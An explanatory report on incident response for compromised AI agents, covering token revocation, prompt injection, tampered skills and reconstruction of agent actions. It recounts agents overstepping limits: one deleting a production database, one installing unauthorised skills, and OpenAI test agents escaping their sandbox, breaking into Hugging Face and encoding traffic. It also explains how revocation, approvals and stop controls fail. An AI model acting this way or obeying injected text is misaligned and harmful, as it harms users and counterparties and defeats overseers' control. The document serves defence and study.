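# Compromised AI agents: reconstructing, reversing and disputing what they did before access was cut off

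## How AI agents act for people, and how they are compromised

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems on someone's behalf. It can send email, edit files, buy things and move money through the accounts of the person or firm it works for. An agent is compromised when it acts, or a credential it holds is used, outside that person or firm's authority, whether or not an attacker is involved. Someone then has to find out when the compromise began and ended, what the agent did in between, and which records of it are reliable, before repairing the damage. Some of the agent's actions can be reversed and others can't, and some of the payments and contracts can be disputed for a limited time.

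Definitions of an AI agent emphasize independence. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". An agent runs in a loop. Software sends the model the user's instruction and any material the task needs, such as a mailbox, a web page or a PDF. The model's output specifies the next step, which the software carries out as a request to an outside system (a "tool call"). The software then returns the result to the model, which produces another step. Many agents connect to outside data and tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol.

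Instructions to an agent are also vaguer than those to ordinary software. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, points out that clicking a button leaves a clear record of what the user wanted. When someone forwards a long email thread to an agent, or uploads a scanned invoice with a spoken command, the agent has to work out how far its authority goes.

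### How an agent gets access

The crudest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it that person's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists the problems with this method. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than the job needs, with no time limit. The user can cut off its access only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses that password. Since people reuse passwords, a leak at one service can open accounts at others.

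OAuth, the standard that Hardt and colleagues are revising, replaces the password with a narrower credential. The user logs in at an authorisation server, which may belong to the service itself, and approves a list of permissions (the "scope"), such as reading files but not changing them. The server then issues the agent an access token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The token is based on a grant, which is a record of what the agent may do, for whom and until when. Access tokens are short-lived to limit the harm if one leaks. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent sends only to the authorisation server in exchange for a new access token. This can keep an agent working for weeks on one approval, without asking the user again every hour.

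An ordinary access token is a bearer token, meaning that anyone who has it can use it without further proof of identity. The OAuth draft recommends, but does not require, tying tokens to a particular sender, who must then prove knowledge of a secret. The authorisation server checks the user's permissions only when it issues a token. After that, the service can check only that the token is valid, so a token can keep working for a while after the user has withdrawn permission.

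To make payments, an agent may hold a card number, permission to start transfers from a bank account, or the private key of a wallet for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The key alone is enough to sign a transfer. Some agents need no credential of their own because they operate a web browser where the user is already logged in. South warns that such agents bypass the controls built around access tokens and scopes and can do whatever the logged-in user could do on the page.

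### Who is involved

The user is the person or firm that the agent acts for and whose accounts it uses. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent's software and usually keeps its logs. The model provider supplies the AI model and is sometimes also the operator. A service is any system that receives the agent's requests, such as a mail server, a bank or a shop. A counterparty is an outside person or organisation affected by what the agent does, such as the recipient of an email, the seller of goods or the other party to a contract.

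The operator, the service and the counterparty each have a different record of what the agent did. The operator normally has the transcript, which is the agent software's record of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. The service has a record of the requests that reached it, and the counterparty often has only an email or an order. South observes that services often log an agent's request in the same way as the user's own action, so a bank's records, for example, may not show that software made a payment. As a remedy, South proposes a token that names both the user and the agent.

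### Four kinds of compromise

The simplest case is a stolen credential, where someone copies the agent's token, card number or wallet key and uses it from another machine. The agent itself may be working correctly. Investigators won't find the thief's requests in the agent's transcript, because those requests never pass through its software. Only the services that received the requests have a trace of them.

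An attacker can compromise an agent through prompt injection without stealing anything. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines the indirect form as one in which an attacker places instructions in a document, web page, email or tool result, and these later enter the model's input through the normal working of the application. The model receives the user's request and the outside material as one body of text, and nothing in that text reliably distinguishes instructions from quoted material. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the developer Willison, describes an example. When a user asked the email assistant Superhuman AI to summarise recent mail, instructions in one untrusted email caused it to send the content of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's online form.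 The company has since fixed the flaw. Security tools built to spot intruders can easily miss an attack like this. According to *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an AI incident need not involve malware, a stolen credential or a network intrusion, and on the network it can look like any other successful request.

The best figures on how often such attacks work come from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants attacked 13 models about 272,000 times in 41 scenarios, and about 8,600 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3 percent. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these. Participants could also read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action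 they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker usually knows less. But a real attacker can send the same poisoned email to a great many people, so even a 0.5 percent success rate is workable.

In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave no sign of it. In one, a user asked the agent to check for urgent email, and a fake marketing message instructed it to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary gave the user no sign that anything was missing. The tool calls were available to inspect, but Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can check such long histories effectively. In *Agents of Chaos*, a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) note that planting an instruction and triggering it are often separate events. Poisoned text can stay in an agent's stored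 memory and take effect in a later session, when the email or web page that carried it is no longer in view.

Attackers can also compromise an agent through a tampered extension or package. Agents gain abilities from add-ons such as "skills" (reusable sets of instructions, sometimes with code), plug-ins, tool servers and ordinary software packages. An attacker who alters one of these, or publishes a malicious one, can reach everybody who installs it. Truong-Le and colleagues distinguish this from prompt injection by mechanism, since a single skill file could serve for either attack. They class an attack as prompt injection if the harm depends on the model following a written instruction, and as a separate attack if it depends on code that runs, during installation or later. The model's good judgement is no defence against such code, which can read secrets, change files and contact outside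 machines. The code may also stay on the computer after the user has cancelled every token the agent held.

Real cases combine these kinds of compromise. An agent compromised by prompt injection can install a malicious package, or create a new credential that someone else then uses like a stolen one.

In the remaining kind, an agent given a legitimate task oversteps its instructions without any attacker involved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) recounts how Replit's coding agent ran destructive commands on a live system despite an explicit freeze on changes. A founder using it reported that "it deleted our production database without permission". Less dramatic versions are easy to produce. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four coding agents given the same harmless request to tidy up destroyed an old settings file that nobody had asked them to remove. The paper treats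 this as a failure of authorisation, not ability, because users rarely list what is off limits and the agent has to infer it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their authority, sorts the pressures that lead them to exceed it into 14 types, only two of which involve malice.

The frequency of overreach in daily use is harder to estimate. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had reported. In 498 of them (7.5 percent), the agent went beyond its task, and in 276 (4.2 percent) it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Users complained 81 times that an agent had asked for permission needlessly. These counts include only what people noticed and chose to report, so they can't give a rate per task.

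*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) suggests that an agent's overreach can be as serious as an attack and hard to undo. After reading some routine, harmless content, an agent took the word "continue" as permission to install software. It went beyond its own project folder to the whole system, then tried to run administrator commands. The researcher in charge stoped it after 12 minutes. About 18 hours later, a second agent, assigned to oversight, found and removed one unauthorised package. A later forensic review found 107 unauthorised skill folders and a damaged registry that was missing 17 original skills. Mapping the damage took days, although the agent was well-meant. A deleted folder or a wrong payment does the same harm with or without an attacker, but when there is no thief and the user disputes a payment, it is harder to determine whether the user authorised it.

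### What incident response covers

Security teams call the organised handling of such events incident response. The current NIST guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), includes breaches of security or acceptable-use policy in its definition of an incident, so overreach can qualify, although all seven of its examples begin with an attacker. The traditional sequence starts with preparation, followed by detection and analysis, in which the team establishes that something has happened and how far it reaches. Containment stops the incident from spreading. Eradication removes what the attacker left behind, such as malicious software and hijacked accounts, and closes the way in. Recovery returns systems to normal operation, and a review afterwards informs the next round of preparation. For containing an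 agent, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists revoking credentials, blocking outgoing connections, freezing queues of waiting tasks and copying the agent's working environment as evidence. The right measure also depends on the kind of compromise. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises blocking the malicious document if the cause is an injection, and disabling the plug-in and replacing every key it could have reached if the cause is a tampered component.

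Revocation, the withdrawal of the agent's permission to act, is part of containment and prevents only future actions. A delivered email stays in the recipient's mailbox, and a supplier who received an acceptance still has it. The usual recovery measures that Nelson and colleagues describe (clean backups, rebuilt systems, new passwords) don't reverse these actions either, because they all apply to the victim's own equipment. *AIR* (2026) describes an automated system that checks after each step whether the agent has caused an incident and, if so, has the agent contain the damage and restore a safe state through its own tools. That helps with a file the agent can put back, but not with money in somebody else's account, where the user needs a bank, a shop or a stranger to cooperate.

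### A running example

The following case is invented to show how different kinds of action differ. A self-employed designer uses an agent that can send email, edit a shared drive, pay with a personal debit card and a personal credit card, send transfers from a business account and use a stablecoin wallet. On Monday at 09:00 the agent opens an invoice that contains hidden instructions, and from then on it acts for the attacker as well as the designer. The designer notices on Wednesday at 14:00 and revokes the agent's access at 14:10. But the agent received a new access token at 14:05, which works until 15:05.

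By then, 54 hours and five minutes have passed and the agent has taken 120 actions, of which 112 were the designer's ordinary business and eight were the attacker's.

| The attacker's action | What remains after revocation |
|---|---|
| Emailed a customer list to a stranger | A copy of the list in the stranger's mailbox |
| Bought goods for $480 with the personal debit card | A charge to the designer's personal bank account |
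| Bought goods for $900 with the personal credit card | A charge on the card account |
| Transferred $6,200 from the business account | The money in another person's account |
| Sent $1,000 in stablecoins | The coins at another wallet address |
| Accepted a twelve-month supply contract | A supplier who expects a year of orders |
| Deleted a shared folder | Missing files for everyone who used the folder |
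| Created a new access key | A credential that may still work |

The four payments total $8,580, but the designer cannot treat them as one loss, because each went by a different route, and two of the accounts are personal while one belongs to the business. The access key has no monetary value, but it could lead to the largest loss, because cancelling the agent's own tokens does not necessarily cancel a key the agent created.

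At 14:10 on Wednesday the designer knows almost none of this. The attacker's eight actions are mixed in with 112 legitimate ones, taken by the same software from the same accounts, and some of the 112 are client emails and file edits that the designer will want to keep. Meghnagi and colleagues advise assessing not only what the attacker did with the compromised session but also what could be reached from it, which here includes the mailbox and everything on the shared drive.

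## When the compromise window opens and closes

To separate the attacker's eight actions from the other 112, the designer needs to know which hours to search. Five points in time matter, and they tend to come from different records.

| Time | What it marks | Where to look | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of compromise | The agent, or a credential it holds, first escapes the user's authority | Transcript, installation records, first use of a token from an unknown machine | Monday 09:00 |
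| First harmful action | Something the user never authorised first takes effect | The services' own logs | Monday 09:20, when the customer list goes out |
| Detection | Someone recognises that something is wrong | Alerts, complaints, the memory of whoever noticed | Wednesday 14:00 |
| Revocation ordered | The user or operator withdraws the agent's permission | The authorisation server's log | Wednesday 14:10 |
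| Last possible effect | No credential or pending task from the compromise can still change anything | Token expiry times, lists of keys, queues of waiting tasks | Wednesday 15:05, or so it seems at first |

The compromise window runs from the start of the compromise to the last moment it could have an effect. That end point is an upper bound and may not match any event. Even if the attacker has stopped acting, the window stays open as long as one compromised credential still works.

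### Why the start is often a range

Detection and the revocation order are easy to date, because a person noticed something or issued the order. The start of the compromise is harder to date. Copying a token leaves no mark on it, so a theft could have happened at any time between the token's issue and the first request that the user can rule out as their own, which can be months apart. With a tampered package, the compromise can't have started before the altered version was released, and the installation record usually narrows down the date.

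For prompt injection, the best evidence is the transcript, which shows when the hostile text entered the model's input. If the designer's operator had deleted it, the compromise could have started at any point in the 40 minutes between the invoice's arrival at 08:40, recorded in the mail server's log, and the customer list leaving at 09:20. The range would be much wider if the instruction had been saved in the agent's memory, where it can remain until a later session, as Truong-Le and colleagues point out. Overreach has no such hidden beginning, but people can still disagree about which step first went beyond the instruction.

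If the designer dates the start of the compromise too late, some harmful actions will look safe. A password that the agent read before the assumed start stays unchanged, a customer whose details leaked gets no warning, and a backup made between the real start and the assumed one may restore a malicious package. Dating the start too early can lead the designer to throw away good work, cancel orders that clients are waiting for, or tell a bank that an ordinary payment was fraudulent.

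It therefore makes sense to keep both ends of the range. The early end suits precautions that do little harm if unnecessary, such as changing a password. A date alone is not enough to support a claim against somebody else, because most of what the agent did inside the window was legitimate. The designer has to show that the attacker was behind the particular action.

### Why revocation takes effect late

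At 14:10 the authorisation server records that the designer has withdrawn permission, but the mail server and the shared drive may keep accepting the agent's access token until it expires. Many access tokens are signed documents that carry their own expiry time, so a service can check them without contacting the issuer. This is quick, and it keeps the service running when the authorisation server is down. Alternatively, the service can check every request with the issuer, or the issuer can send out revocation notices. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* takes the strict view that a permission nobody checks at the moment of action is "a recommendation, not a constraint".

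If the user cancels only the access token, the agent can use its refresh token to get another. Cancelling the refresh token or the whole grant prevents the agent from getting new access tokens, but those already issued, such as the one from 14:05, may still work.

An agent may also have passed part of its permission to other agents. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw these handovers as a graph, in which each arrow is one delegation and an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. Withdrawing a delegation *e* from the graph *G* should then disable exactly this set of agents:

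T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that have a path leading to them, and the backslash means "leaving out". The resulting set contains every agent that could be reached only through *e*.

Simpler methods can disable too many agents or too few. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate to the same specialist. If withdrawing the scheduling agent's delegation disables everything below it, the specialist stops working for billing too. And if the specialist has handed a task to another company's agent, a revocation that covers only the first company's records doesn't reach that agent. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. Thirteen of the 25 contained an agent with more than one source of authority, and in eight the sharing crossed organisational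 lines. Disabling everything below the withdrawn delegation wrongly cut off shared agents in 320 cases. Withdrawing several delegations at once can cause the opposite error. Either the scheduling agent's delegation or the billing agent's is enough to keep the specialist running, so software that works out each withdrawal separately leaves it running even when both are withdrawn.

Work that the agent has already handed over can also continue after its permission ends. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, mention queued messages whose approval someone has since withdrawn, and retries of operations that may already have succeeded. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The person in charge then successfully cancels the task,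 revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit, but a remote worker can still pick up the queued message and complete the reservation. Shutting down the worker is a poor remedy, because the worker may also be doing legitimate work for someone else.

Finally, a request may already be in progress when access is revoked. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, calls the last point at which anyone can still prevent an action its "effect frontier", and shows that a revocation can be complete everywhere and still fail to prevent the action. In a test on Kafka, a system that stores and passes messages between programs, Santos-Grueiro paused a request just after Kafka had approved it, withdrew the permission, and waited until every server in the group had applied the change. When the request resumed, it still wrote its message. Santos-Grueiro closed this gap, for the one type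 of write tested, with a gate that blocks new uses of the permission and reports the revocation as complete only after earlier requests have finished.

The same thing can happen with a person's approval, which an agent may read some time before it acts. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found 17 security advisories, all since fixed, in three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed, and in the other 12 it had never covered what the agent did. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval again at the instant the action becomes final. *Lingering Authority* (2026) takes a related approach for coding agents. Each temporary permission has its own numbered handle, which the system disables when the job closes so the agent can't reuse it. Zhu and Wang note that this doesn't stop a request that the system let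 through just before closure.

### Stop buttons

Software for building agents usually offers some way to cancel a run, set a time limit or hold an action for approval. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) lists what people reasonably expect of these controls. An action that needs approval should not happen before the decision, and a rejected action should never happen. When a paused run resumes, each action should happen at most once. After the software reports that a run has stopped, nothing more from that run should take effect.

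None of the six open-source frameworks that Khan tested met this standard. The tests used small scripted programs without an AI model, so the failures came from the frameworks, not a model's bad judgement. In each framework, at least one kind of tool could complete its action after a reported cancellation, often because the tool runs on a separate thread of the program that the cancellation doesn't reach.

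Five of the frameworks can hold an action for approval, and in all five a second action in the same step went ahead while the first waited. Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, so even a user who rejected the request immediately would have been too late to stop them. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran during the pause.

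It's less clear how much this matters day to day. In tasks designed to elicit the problem, GPT-4o proposed the risky combination of actions in 14 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent. In more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time and the flaw did not appear, although Khan could trigger it reliably with injected text. Khan also ranks actions after a cancellation as less severe than the approval failure because they usually involve only the one action under way, though for the designer that action could be the $6,200 transfer.

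Other controls do less than their names suggest. According to *Airlock* (2026), the A2A protocol, which agents use to pass tasks to each other, has no command to cancel everything. The operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one by one, and the protocol guarantees only that each cancellation will be attempted. CrewAI, another framework, has time limits but no stop command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds the model, reports that when a stop closes an open request for approval, the model may receive a message that someone denied the request, although nobody did. Anyone who later reads the transcript could mistake that for a real decision.

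### How to tell that the window has closed

A page that confirms "access removed" shows that the issuer has recorded the revocation. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, count this as the first of six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a notice.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system checks and stores it.
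5. Every gateway (a checkpoint between the agent and its tools) enforces it.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a stated period of observation.

An experiment with eight gateways showed that the fourth stage is not enough. Two receivers each passed notices to four gateways, and only the link between one receiver and its gateways was cut. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, but in all 30 repetitions its gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. About half the calls got through because the design cut off half the gateways, so the result doesn't measure how often such faults occur in practice. In another version of the experiment, a live agent chose its own next steps. When the notice reached every gateway, the agent made 31 further attempts and changed nothing. With the link cut, it made 145 changes after the revocation.

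Suppose two revocations look identical through the fourth stage. Every gateway receives the first, but one gateway misses the second and lets an action through. Someone who sees only the first four stages has the same evidence in both cases, so they cannot tell which case they are in.

Zhu and Wang extend the problem to several services at once. They allow three verdicts: the old permission can no longer cause any action, it still can, or the evidence is inconclusive. If a service offers no way to look up pending work, block it or wait for it to expire, the verdict stays inconclusive however much time passes. They prove that their method never wrongly declares an agent's permission finished, but the proof assumes a complete list of the services, queues and credentials that the agent's work could reach, which the user lacks after a compromise. They tested 17 staged cases on a local simulation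 with no outside services. A scheduled action still went through when they only cancelled the task or only retired the permission at its source, but not when they also blocked the action at the receiving end.

Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) is about checking evidence that an agent is finished. According to Zhu and Wang, Lee's method sorts the evidence into four groups (authority, execution, commitments and operational state) and checks it against a standard fixed beforehand. The designer's twelve-month supply contract would presumably count as unfinished under this method, even after every credential had stopped working.

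### The example: 54 hours or 73

The 54 hours and five minutes up to Wednesday 15:05 cover only the agent's own tokens. The access key that the agent created for the attacker keeps working until the designer finds and disables it on Thursday at 10:00, so the full window is 73 hours. The agent's transcript can't show what was done with the key in the last 18 hours and 55 minutes, because whoever held it could use it without the agent.

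South separates revocation, which ends an agent's active access, from the permanent removal of its identity and everything attached to it. A revoked identity can keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems. The designer should ask each service for every key, login, forwarding rule and connected application created since Monday morning, then do the same for anything created with the key. Even the 73-hour figure is correct only if this second search finds nothing and no task is still queued.

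### Revocation date and invalidity date

Certificate systems have long had to deal with actions taken between a theft and its discovery. A person who signs documents with a private key has a certificate from a certificate authority confirming that the key is theirs. If a thief copies the key, the authority adds the certificate to a public revocation list. RFC 5280 (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the internet standard for these lists, gives each entry a revocation date, which is when the authority processed the revocation. An entry can also carry an invalidity date, from which the authority knows or suspects that someone else had the key. The invalidity date can be earlier than the dates of lists the authority has already published, but the revocation date should not be, so that it still shows when others could first have known about the theft.

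Suppose a thief copies a signing key on 1 March and the certificate authority revokes the certificate on 10 March. A signature made on 5 March predates the revocation but is still suspect. Without a trusted timestamp, nobody can tell whether a signature was made before the theft, because the thief can write 20 February in the document. Under RFC 3161 (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), the signer sends a digital fingerprint of the signature to an independent authority, which adds the time and signs the result. A signature with such a timestamp from 20 February existed before the theft and can stand.

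The two dates also apply to agents. In the example, the revocation date is Wednesday 14:10 and the invalidity date is Monday 09:00. An independent record of time is just as useful, because a compromised agent, or a thief with its signing key, might backdate a receipt.

The consequences of an invalidity date carry over less well to agents. Someone can check a signature years later and reject it, but a bank acts on a payment request immediately, so a date the user supplies on Thursday can't stop Tuesday's transfer. Rejecting everything after the invalidity date would also be far too blunt. An honest signer can sign a few documents again with a new key, but the designer can't resend 112 emails, edits and payments as if the first ones had never happened. For an agent, the invalidity date marks the actions that someone needs to review.

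The usual tools don't record when a compromise began. OAuth's standard revocation request names the token to cancel but has no field for that time. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026), a draft standard, proposes signed notices that each revoke the authorisation for one action and that others can verify offline. These would suit the designer's case better because they could cover the eight actions and leave the rest alone, but they only work where each action had its own signed authorisation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would have the parties agree by contract, in advance, on the status of earlier and later actions. Without such an agreement, the outcome may depend on when the bank or the supplier received notice.

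### A real window: Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chat agent for company websites, owned by the sales software firm Salesloft. Customers had connected it to other services, most often to their customer records at Salesforce, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that an attacker used stolen tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft announced a security problem and, together with Salesforce, revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. By the public record, detection and revocation came 12 days after the first known harmful action. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

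The start is much less certain. The security firm Mandiant found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, which held its source code, between March and June. The attacker later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens, but the findings, which Salesloft published in September, don't include the date. The compromise began in March if counted from the first intrusion, on an unknown date before 8 August if counted from the theft of the tokens, or on 8 August if counted from their first known use.

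The end of the compromise window also moved. Google first described a problem with Drift's Salesforce connection, but on 28 August it reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September.

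Revoking Drift's tokens didn't end the compromise for many customers, because the attacker had searched the copied records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data service Snowflake, none of which the revocation affected. *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (2025) dates the theft of Cloudflare's data to 12–17 August and says the company learned of the breach on 23 August, three days after the revocation. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen support messages. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them, and replaced them all.

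## Reconstructing what the agent did

The designer now has a window of 73 hours to search, using the operator's transcript and the services' logs. The designer needs both because a transcript entry for a payment shows that the agent sent a request, but not always that the bank carried it out, and the bank's entry may not show that the request came from the agent.

### Collecting the records

The first job is to save the records before they expire. Operators delete old transcripts, and many services keep detailed logs for only a limited time. On Wednesday afternoon the designer should download the transcript and write to the operator, the mail provider, the bank and the other services, asking them to keep everything from early Monday onwards. Cleaning up can also destroy evidence. If the designer deletes the poisoned invoice without copying it, they lose the best evidence of where the attacker's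 instructions came from.

Next, the designer lists every credential the agent held or created and every system each one could reach. In this case, the list includes every account the designer had connected and everything the new access key opens. The list determines which logs to request, so nobody will search a system that is missing from it.

The designer can then collect the transcript and the services' logs. Requesting all activity on the accounts is safer than requesting only what is labelled as the agent's. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the agent's tool calls and their results in the original order, together with the user's actual request and the channel it came through. They would also keep the agent's own explanation of its actions, marked as generated text, and any table that links the agent's short labels for its inputs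 to the stored records. Their experiments show that without this table, what would have been a finding can be only a guess.

### Matching the entries

An identifier gives the firmest match. A mail server assigns each message an ID and a bank gives each payment a reference, and the transcript also contains that string if the service returned it to the agent. Without a shared identifier, the designer has to rely on time and content, such as a transfer of the same amount to the same account a few seconds later. Time alone is weak evidence because clocks drift and systems use different time zones. For example, 02:28 UTC on 9 July is the evening of 8 July in California, so two companies can record the same event under different dates. Content alone is also weak evidence if the agent regularly pays the same supplier the same amount.

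An action that appears in both the transcript and the service's records almost certainly happened. If it appears only in the transcript, the request may have failed or never arrived, or, less often, someone may have falsified the entry. If it appears only in the service's records, the designer may have done it personally, or someone may have used a stolen credential. The designer should mark these entries as unmatched rather than force a match.

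Here is how three of the attacker's eight actions might look at this stage:

| | Customer list emailed | $6,200 transferred | Access key created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Monday 09:20, with a message ID | Tuesday 11:31, no reference because the connection timed out | Tuesday 16:10, with the key's ID |
| Service's log | The same message ID, accepted for delivery | The same amount to the same account at 11:32 | The same key ID, and no changes made with the key |
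| Matched by | Identifier | Time and content | Identifier |
| Where the instruction or target came from | The recipient's address appears only in the invoice | The account number appears only in the invoice | Only the invoice asks for a key |
| Still unknown | Whether the stranger read or forwarded the list | Where the money went next | Whether anyone copied files, because the service doesn't log downloads |

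The transfer timed out, and an agent that gets no answer may try again, so the designer should check the bank's log for a second payment of $6,200.

### Tracing an action to the text behind it

Tracing the recipient, account number or file name in each action to where it first appeared helps separate the attacker's actions from the designer's. It may have first appeared in the designer's request, in a trusted source such as the bank's list of past payees, or only in outside material such as an email.

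*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection that includes a simulated bank. In two runs, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the honest run, the agent pays the supplier's account, using the number returned by the lookup. In the other, it pays an account whose number appears only in the text of an email. The payment call alone doesn't show which run was honest.

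They tested this idea on recorded runs of GPT-4o, an older model. In the banking tests, a rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2 percent of successful attacks but also flagged 44 percent of harmless runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to accounts not listed as a sender or recipient in the agent's earlier records caught 70 percent of the attacks and flagged 24 percent of harmless runs. The 24 percent figure is rough because it is based on just 25 harmless runs. Even so, it shows that a new payee is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove an attack, since people often pay new suppliers.

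An attacker can also plant false evidence of where an account number came from. Kekatos and colleagues inserted one line into the recorded material that made the attacker's account look like an existing contact. This reversed the verdict in 94 percent of the 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged. They then changed the rule so that an account counted as known only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line no longer worked in any run, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup could still defeat the new rule. An email describing someone as a regular supplier is therefore weak evidence, and the bank's own payment history is much stronger.

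One action can also mix the user's wishes with the attacker's. If the designer had asked the agent to pay the invoice, the task would have been genuine and only the account number false. The amount, the payee and the task are therefore worth checking separately. Some actions will still be unclear, and the designer should list these as unresolved and name the missing record, rather than add them to the attacker's total.

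### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to carry out a far larger reconstruction in July 2026, after AI agents broke into its production systems. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. They left their isolated test environment and looked for a way to pass the test. This was a very large case of overreach, since no outsider had taken over the agents and OpenAI calls their actions unintended in its technical report.

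Hugging Face had to start its investigation without knowing whose agents were involved. When it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but still didn't know which model was behind them. It published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The investigators had recovered about 17,600 actions, which they grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and the few that mattered were scattered among thousands that led nowhere.

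Most victims would not have had such a detailed record. The agents had been working from a code sandbox on another company's infrastructure, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from there while it was stopping the intrusion. It then matched these to its own platform's logs. Because it retrieved only some of the agents' logs, they may have taken more than the 17,600 actions it recovered. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security firm HiddenLayer, is based on more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories, where outsiders could examine them.

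The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so investigators could not read some of the evidence in the logs until they reproduced the encoding key. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT firm, a plain scan found only 25 percent of the secrets they eventually recovered. A company that stopped at the plain scan would not know that it needed to replace the other credentials. Similarly, the designer could search outgoing mail for a customer's name and miss a leaked list because it was sent in a compressed file.

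Hugging Face used AI models for much of this work, and says that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies (Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze). The analysis required sending them many real attack commands, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

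### How two companies found that they had the same incident

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the break-in on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity by agents in its research systems, but nothing yet linked that activity to Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and they found Hugging Face credentials in those files. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems.

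According to OpenAI, this meant the companies might be investigating the same incident. It wasn't conclusive, because some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, where someone else could have found them. But Hugging Face had also found the name of an internal OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. All three matches would be hard to explain by coincidence. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

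OpenAI also had the agents' transcripts, which Hugging Face lacked. It let three researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the AI safety group Redwood Research study about 1,300 of the transcripts. They spent six days at OpenAI and also had a copy of the agents' message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, the researchers took 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The designer could run the same check by picking ten emails from the mail server's log and looking for each in the transcript.

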